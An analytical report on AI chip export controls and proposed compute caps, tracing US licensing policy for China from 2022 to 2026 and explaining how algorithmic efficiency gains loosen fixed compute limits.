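# Detecting the gradual loosening of AI chip export controls and compute caps

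## What the limits are and what counts as loosening them

Export controls on AI chips forbid companies to send the most powerful processors to certain countries or users without a government licence. The United States has had such controls since October 2022. Compute caps go further by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system or hold in chips. Researchers have drafted several such caps as treaties, but no state has accepted one.

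Both kinds of limit can weaken while remaining in force. A government can revise a number in a rule or start granting licences it used to refuse. Companies can grow until they are just under the limit, and better software can get more out of the permitted computing power. Here, "loosening" means any such change that lets more computing power through a limit. Much of it is deliberate and may well be sensible, since some rules start out too strict. But small steps are easy to miss, so a legislature or treaty partner that would have objected to their combined effect may never get the chance.

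### Why chips, and what a licence does

AI systems improve through better algorithms, which can be emailed across borders, and through more computing power, which requires chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think outsiders could verify a limit on chips because they are physical and frontier AI needs thousands of specialised, expensive ones.

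Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used in AI processors; three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory; and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with leverage over a few of these firms can influence where nearly every new AI chip goes.

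An export licence permits a particular exporter to send specified chips, in a specified quantity, to a particular buyer. In the United States, exporters apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides under a published licensing policy. That policy matters as much as the list of controlled chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to send advanced chips to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, meaning that officials refused them unless there was a special reason to approve them. It set a presumption of approval for other destinations under the controls, except for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in one of the embargoed places. Case-by-case review falls between the two, with officials judging each application on its merits. Moving a chip from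 a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can let many more chips through without changing the chip's technical definition.

### How the rules measure computing power

The US rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by length makes 8-bit and 16-bit figures roughly comparable.

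Researchers often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia lists the server-module version at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. An earlier datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024) explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and that the speed is half as high without it. The US rule counts only the speed without sparsity, which is about 990 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 990 by the 16-bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800, and the 8-bit speed (3,958, halved, times 8) gives the same result. Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to put a chip in the strictest category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A second test, TPP divided by the area of the silicon, caught smaller chips that pack their computing densely.

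These calculations use the manufacturer's advertised figures, so anyone can check them. The rule requires exporters to use the highest advertised values. The regulations, in an August 2026 copy hosted by CustomsMobile, also require licence applicants to state a shipment's aggregate TPP, which is the sum of its chips' values. For an order of 1,000 H100s, that is about 15.8 million.

FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, however long the run takes, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of computation. A run's total can be estimated as the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand H100s at half their 16-bit peak perform about 5 × 10^18 operations a second. They would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in about eight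 months.

An inspector can count the chips in a building, but will find it much harder to establish how many operations those chips have performed.

### Export controls, reporting thresholds and treaty caps

Export controls restrict where chips go, but they don't limit the size of training runs in the United States or China, so a company may do as large a training run as the chips it already has allow.

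Some laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties, and people easily mistake these thresholds for caps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires disclosure and incident reporting, with the heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year. A developer may exceed either threshold if it meets the duties. If the EU raised its threshold, no additional training would become legal, but regulators would hear about fewer runs, which matters to anyone who hoped to use those reports as a warning.

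A real compute cap would forbid training runs above a set size. The most concrete draft comes from Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. It would ban every new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

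The numbers are reasonably consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s at half their 16-bit peak would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The ban would also immediately make it unlawful to repeat the training runs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

MIRI's draft allows the parties to change these thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and it deliberately limits how many states must consent to a change. At first, the governing council would consist of the United States and China. This would make it easier to lower the cap if algorithms improve, but also easier to raise it if both governments wanted to. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) explicitly provides for an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

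Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found numerical thresholds in four: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's proposal, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Bans computing speed above | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | no figure | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100-equivalents |
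| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

People who want a compute cap evidently disagree widely about where to set it. The thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand, and the two ceilings on computing speed equal the 16-bit speed of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

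As of late November 2026, there was no public sign of a compute cap between states, in force or under negotiation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November. When their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That understanding concerns weapons and command, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained it. President Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist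 regulation" of the technology. Without a compute cap between states to study, evidence about how caps loosen has to come from export controls and from older treaties on other subjects.

### Four ways a limit loosens

The clearest form of loosening is a rule change, in which the authority that set the limit rewrites it. The best-known recent case is the licensed sale to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip well above the 4,800 performance threshold. Rule changes normally produce a dated document.

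Officials can loosen controls in practice without changing the text of the rules. They might keep case-by-case review but refuse a tenth of applications instead of half, or they might stop enforcing a rule. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a framework for the worldwide spread of advanced AI chips, which included allocations of computing power for individual countries. That May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The August 2026 copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile still includes instructions for calculating TPP for a country with such an allocation, so someone who monitored only the text would have missed the change.

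Conduct at the limit occurs when users move closer to a limit without any action by the government. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to fall just below the thresholds in the 2023 rule. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could likewise plan repeated training runs at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, each legal with approval, and use up nearly all the headroom the drafters may have seen as a safety margin.

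Technical change can loosen a limit without anyone deciding to change it. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable systems every year.

None of the four is a violation in itself. A government can lawfully amend its own rule by the proper procedure, an official can lawfully use the discretion that the rule grants, and anyone who stays just under a limit is obeying it. Violations such as smuggling chips, naming a false buyer on a licence application, hiding chips from an inspector or training past a ban call for investigators and penalties, whereas somebody has to notice lawful loosening and decide whether it should stand.

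The boundary is unclear in a few places, though. Smuggling breaks the law, but a government that knows about it and stops prosecuting it has loosened the controls in practice. Conduct that stays just within one limit can also break another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together. Each site might comply with a limit on its own size while the joint run exceeded a limit on training.

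A treaty also limits what a government may lawfully do alone. The United States can currently relax its export controls without breaking an international commitment. MIRI's agreement relies on its members to keep AI chips away from non-members, so a member that quietly granted more export licences could be in breach, even if its domestic law allowed them.

### Who could notice

A legislature may want to know whether its executive still applies the policy it announced. The US Congress is better placed than most to find out. BIS wrote in the 2023 rule that statute requires it to withhold licensing information unless release is in the national interest, with a limited exception for requests from congressional committees with jurisdiction. Such a committee can request the licence files and check them for looser practice, which the public generally cannot do.

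Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan have a commercial reason to watch for loosening, because their companies lose sales when they restrict exports of chipmaking equipment alongside the United States. Allied governments see published rules on the same day as everyone else, and they can observe the chips that arrive in their own ports and data centres. They learn of American licence decisions only if Washington shares them.

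A treaty partner would be suspicious from the start and would want physical access. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in, whereas chips that report their own location would first need better protection against tampering. Satellites need nobody's permission, but they detect only large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided that nobody is trying to hide them. A limit of 16 chips is far below that threshold, and to check compliance at that scale a treaty partner would depend on declarations, inspections, informants and purchase records.

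Journalists, researchers and voters can use the published rules and datasheets to catch a rule change and recompute a chip's TPP. They know more about who owns the chips than about where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, gives the location of 15 percent.

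## How US controls on AI chips for China changed from 2022 to 2026

Before October 2022, most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best AI chips without an American licence. The US government has since tightened its controls more often than it has loosened them, but in 2026 it was licensing sales of a chip three times as powerful as the one at its original limit.

### The chips designed around the first rules

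McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that the October 2022 rule banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as the A100 or better. The A100 is a 2020 chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000. The rule was meant to keep Chinese developers from assembling the very large numbers of chips that frontier models need.

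This rule banned exports of a chip to China only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China with slower data exchange than the H100, its best chip in early 2023, but the same total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. The slower exchange made large clusters of H800s less efficient, but didn't reduce the number of operations each chip could do per second.

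BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS replaced the interconnect speed test with one based on performance density (TPP divided by silicon area). Exporters now had to notify BIS before shipping chips in a "grey zone" below the main limits. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because it worried about resale to China. The strongest data-centre chip Nvidia could still sell in China was the H20. Its TPP was about 2,370, which was 15 percent of the H800's and just below 2,400, one of the lower thresholds in the new rule.

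The next two steps made it harder for China to produce its own chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. Despite the controls, TSMC had by then produced nearly three million processor dies that went into Huawei's AI chips.

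### Reversals in 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025, the worldwide framework that BIS later declined to enforce, mainly dealt with chip sales to countries other than China. It changed little for direct sales to China, which already faced a presumption of denial. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allies could receive chips without a licence, while many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

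When BIS rescinded the framework that May, it left the older China controls in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export rules. The decision therefore loosened the controls for much of the world but slightly tightened them for China.

Sales of Nvidia's H20 stopped in April 2025 after BIS sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without changing the published rule. That summer the administration agreed to grant the licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue, again without changing any threshold. Citing security concerns, Beijing then told Chinese companies not to use the chip, according to *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in the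 Hindustan Times.

Trade talks with China led to another quick reversal. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. On 12 November, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation that press accounts said would have half the performance of the flagship B300. President Trump said in August that he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked the idea before Trump met Xi Jinping in the autumn. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the older H200 to "approved customers" in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. A person familiar with the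 matter called this a compromise, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval To Sell H200 AI Chips In China*.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | Memory bandwidth | US policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 1 | 4,000 GB/s | licences since summer 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 6.7 | 4,800 GB/s | case-by-case review since January 2026 |
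| B30A | about 30,000 (speculative) | 12.7 | 4,000 GB/s (speculative) | refused |

The H20 is a degraded version of the H200. Nvidia mainly cut the calculating speed, which TPP measures. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, differs by only 20 percent. Training a model depends mostly on TPP, while running a finished model often depends more on memory. The step from H20 to H200 was therefore very large for Chinese companies that train models, but much smaller for those that only run them.

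### What the January 2026 rule permits

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law on 15 January and took effect the day it was published. The export control statute exempts such rules from the usual comment period, so outsiders could not comment on a draft.

BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, but the B30A's TPP would be too high to qualify.

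The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from a third country and for Chinese companies' sites abroad. If Alibaba applied for H200s in Hangzhou, BIS would judge the application on its merits, but it would presume denial if Alibaba wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

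The chips are made in Taiwan, and on their way to China they have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, suggests that this detour may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

The volume limit is the most unusual part. The exporter must show that the aggregate TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers for domestic use. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Because both totals cover the same chip, the limit allows at most one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped for use in the United States.

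Because the American total is cumulative, the allowance never shrinks, but it stops growing once Americans stop buying the chip. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales and so no allowance, which makes the January rule harder to design around than the 2022 and 2023 rules.

An exporter must also certify or document a good deal else:

- The sale won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
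- The chips won't go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, who may not have remote access to them either.
- The buyer screens its own customers and has described its physical security, and the exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips won't pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
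- An independent American laboratory has checked the chips' performance before they leave the country, for which it may test a sample from each batch.

If an application lacks these certifications, or a commitment to provide them before export, it falls back under the presumption of denial.

CNAS considers the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Chips can change hands once they are in China, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military, so a cloud provider there is unlikely to tell the US government honestly who its customers are. CNAS also doubts that any exporter can credibly promise not to delay American orders. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, and the memory maker SK Hynix had sold out through 2026.

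These objections are strong for anything that happens inside China, but weaker for the performance limits and the 50 percent volume limit, since an American laboratory can measure a chip's performance and Nvidia must provide its US sales figures. But the volume limit constrains the exporter more than the government. As CNAS notes, the administration may approve sales above it, because a presumption of denial still allows exceptions.

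### How much computing power the exports could add

CNAS estimated how many chips the volume limit allows. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips by the end of 2025, and estimated that 2 million of them were H200s. AMD's MI325X added the equivalent of 97,000 H200s. CNAS assumed that 85 percent went to American customers, because the United States had roughly that share of the world's AI computing power outside China in early 2025. Half of the American total is about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

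CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce about 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, so China would import more than twice what it made if it bought its full allowance. If BIS licensed every type of chip that qualifies, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million. The 85 percent is probably the least reliable number, because it describes where AI chips of all kinds were, not who bought H200s.

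McGuire, who wrote before the rule came out, considered sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. In that scenario, China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the first 3 million chips equally and each put its share in a single data centre, each data centre would be nearly three times the size of the largest operating in late 2025. On CNAS's figures, however, the 50 percent limit would hold H200 sales to less than a third of McGuire's 3 million. His scenario mainly shows how much China's gain in computing power depends on whether the administration keeps to that limit.

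Selling the B30A to China, which was refused, would have mattered more. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) calculated the American lead in newly acquired computing power in 2026 under nine scenarios. They measured computing power in B300-equivalents, of which American companies would make 6.89 million and Chinese companies 167,000. Three quarters of the American chips that didn't go to China would stay in the United States.

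If no American chips reached China, the United States would acquire 31 times as much computing power as China (6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000). If China bought 26 percent of Nvidia's output, its share before the controls, the lead would fall to between 3.3 and 4 times, depending on whether factories could produce extra chips. With heavy stockpiling, it would fall to about 2 times. In the most extreme scenario, where all American chipmakers sold to China and supply was fixed, China would acquire slightly more computing power than the United States.

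The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the H200's effect. A B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, twice that of the B30A. By this measure, 890,000 H200s equal about 234,000 B300s in computing power. Adding them to China's own production reduces the American lead from 31 times to about 13 times. That reduction is substantial, but much smaller than in the B30A scenarios. It is also slightly smaller than the effect of smuggling estimated by Adamson and colleagues, who assume that 276,000 B300-equivalents would reach China illegally in 2026 if enforcement stayed weak.

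All three think-tank analyses argue for strict controls, and their larger figures are based on the assumption that China would buy about as much as the US government allowed.

### What China received

By May 2026 the US government had approved about 880,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese buyers, close to CNAS's estimate of the total allowance. But Reuters found that none had been delivered by then, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

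The obstacle to H200 sales was largely Chinese policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. At the beginning of the year, according to CNAS, Chinese customs reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. Neither instruction appeared in a published regulation.

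Beijing relaxed its position a little in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought it wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. Regulators wanted most of the remaining chips to stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. Tom's Hardware calculates that Nvidia's stockpile of about 500,000 would draw 625 megawatts, more than the combined capacity of the city's data centres.

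By November, about 600,000 Nvidia chips had piled up in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under US law these chips have already been exported to China. If Beijing approved the imports, a large amount of computing power could enter the mainland quickly, perhaps without any new decision in Washington.

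Nvidia's accounts also suggest modest sales. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts this at 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 percent in the previous quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the Hopper family includes other chips besides the H200. The figure can't include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would mean an implausibly low price of $4,000 each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

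Chinese companies have meanwhile placed much larger orders for a product that complies with the thresholds. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price above $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200, and the orders may not all be delivered, but tracking only H200 licences would miss them.

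### The dispute over the H200

The official justification is that a control fixed in one year makes little sense a few years later. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology," Kessler said in January, as quoted by Financial Express. Performance figures partly support his argument. In October 2022 the A100, which the first rule banned, had about a third of the TPP of the H100, Nvidia's newest chip. In January 2026 the H200, which Washington now permits, had about a quarter of the TPP of a B300. Its TPP was therefore slightly lower, relative to the best American chip, than the A100's was in 2022. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations old.

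The January rule sets fixed numbers and has no formula for updating them, so officials would have to decide on each increase separately. A limit that follows the frontier could instead keep the gap between the US and China constant. CNAS expects chipmakers to cite the H200 decision to argue for selling more advanced chips, but it accepts that the American lead will widen if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed.

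Supporters also hope sales will keep Chinese developers using American products. Nvidia has argued that China has many of the world's best AI researchers, that the United States should want them to use American technology, and that restrictions only help Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick backed H200 sales as a way for Nvidia to compete with Huawei without letting China overtake the United States.

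McGuire replies that Huawei couldn't fill the orders anyway, as do Adamson and colleagues. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, far more than public estimates suggested, they would provide only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans contained no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Adamson and colleagues identify memory as the tightest bottleneck, because they expect China to make enough in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's best chips. Investigators who took apart Huawei's AI chips had always found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If Huawei couldn't fill the orders, most H200s sold to China would add to its production instead of replacing it.

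These forecasts date from late 2025, but prices a year later suggest that the shortage was real. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if Huawei could supply enough comparable chips.

Both analyses predicted the Chinese government's behavior less well. McGuire called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain a better chip, and Adamson and colleagues expected such restrictions to be brief or limited. The US then offered a better chip, but China held the bulk of the shipments at the border for most of a year. The Chinese government has evidently been willing to accept a shortage to protect its own chip industry.

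Beijing's restrictions weaken the commercial case for the H200 policy, because Nvidia can't keep Chinese customers it isn't allowed to supply. They also meant that most of the harm critics feared had not happened by November 2026. Both outcomes provide little evidence of what would happen if Beijing let the chips in.

### Steady erosion or movement both ways

The latest change mainly tightened the controls. On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. At the same time it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no change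 to the review policy for the H200.

BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS's position will probably surprise many of the companies involved, because the rule's text didn't expressly cover such rentals and BIS had appeared to tolerate them. On BIS's reading, the November rule mostly restored a limit that had loosened in practice.

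The last column of the table gives the strongest Nvidia data-centre chip that a Chinese company could legally obtain, with a licence where necessary.

| Date | Direction | Legal form | Strongest chip (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | tighter | rule | H800 (15,800) |
| October 2023 | tighter | rule | H20 (2,370) |
| December 2024 | tighter, on memory | rule | H20 (2,370) |
| January 2025 | tighter, mostly outside China | rule | H20 (2,370) |
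| April 2025 | tighter | licence practice (letter to Nvidia) | below the H20 |
| May 2025 | looser, outside China | non-enforcement | below the H20 |
| Summer 2025 | looser | licence practice | H20 (2,370) |
| September 2025 | tighter, on affiliates | rule | H20 (2,370) |
| November 2025 | looser, on affiliates | rule | H20 (2,370) |
| 8 December 2025 | looser | announcement | H20 (2,370); H200 promised |
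| 15 January 2026 | looser | rule | H200 (15,800) |
| 19 November 2026 | tighter, on rental and five countries | rule | H200 (15,800), though Nvidia had stopped shipping |

Seven of the twelve entries are tightenings and five are loosenings, and two of the loosenings belong to the same decision on the H200. The controls have not loosened steadily. Morrison Foerster concludes that BIS has expanded them since 2022 "in fits and starts", which is a fair description of their scope, since they now cover more products, more countries and more ways of using a chip.

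How much the permitted performance of a single chip has risen depends on the baseline. From the H20 to the H200, it rose 6.7 times in one step. But the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. McGuire's description of the H200 as substantially more powerful than any chip previously available for export to China is therefore true in comparison with the H20 but not, by TPP, with the H800.

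The president announced the largest loosening himself, so it was neither gradual nor hard to see. The smaller ones were harder to notice. Six of the seven tightenings were published as rules, compared with two of the five loosenings. The other three loosenings were licence decisions, a promise not to enforce and a post on social media. Twelve entries are too few to establish a general pattern, but someone who followed only the official register would have had a fairly complete record of the tightenings and would have learned of the H200 decision five weeks late.

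## How a fixed compute limit loosens without being changed

Officials in Washington decided on each of those twelve changes. A compute limit can also loosen without a policy decision, because developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing or find computing that the limit doesn't count.

### What the same cap permits later

Training becomes more efficient as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A compute cap set at GPT-3's level in 2020 would have permitted both models.

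Researchers express this algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor, a. If a is 3, a developer needs only a third as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. A cap that stays at its original level therefore lets through what a higher cap would have let through at the start:

effective limit after t years = original limit × a^t

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the effective limit after two years is nine times higher, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the effective limit is 36 times higher, at 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Proposed treaty bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The effective limit of a cap set at the bottom of that range would reach the top in a little over six years at the slower rate, and in less than four at the faster one.

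The formula describes a developer who trains right at the cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the performance effect and distinguishes it from the access effect, in which people with much less compute become able to train models they couldn't train before. The access effect matters most near a treaty's lowest compute threshold. MIRI's draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, and at a = 3 a model that takes 10^23 FLOP today would fall below that threshold in about two years. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that in the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

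### How large the yearly gain is

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They recorded the size, training data and date of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's error in predicting standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the error from the model's size and the amount of data, and added a term that makes both count for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

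*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) included some of what developers do afterwards. It put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rises by 0.168 points per unit of log compute. Frontier models gained a further 0.297 points a year that compute didn't explain. Together, these figures imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on the 0.168, and the three families taken separately are consistent with any factor from 1 to 50.

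MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI treaty draft, instead tracks the least compute any model had used so far to reach each level of a combined benchmark score. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and by a factor of about 60 a year in an average weighted by Scher's own judgement.

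Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader objected that so wide a range showed the method was unreliable. Scher reran the analysis without two models the reader thought unusually inefficient, and the weighted figure fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The reader agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

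| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Effective limit of a 10^25 FLOP cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10^27 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 2.6 × 10^27 to 3.6 × 10^28 |

### Which rate applies under a cap

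Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But if a cap bound everyone, developers would eventually run out of larger models to copy, so Scher's figures probably overstate how fast such a cap would loosen. Chinese companies under export controls do have better-equipped rivals to learn from, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one for them.

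Part of the measured gain may also come from the growth of compute itself. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new designs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes that depend on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

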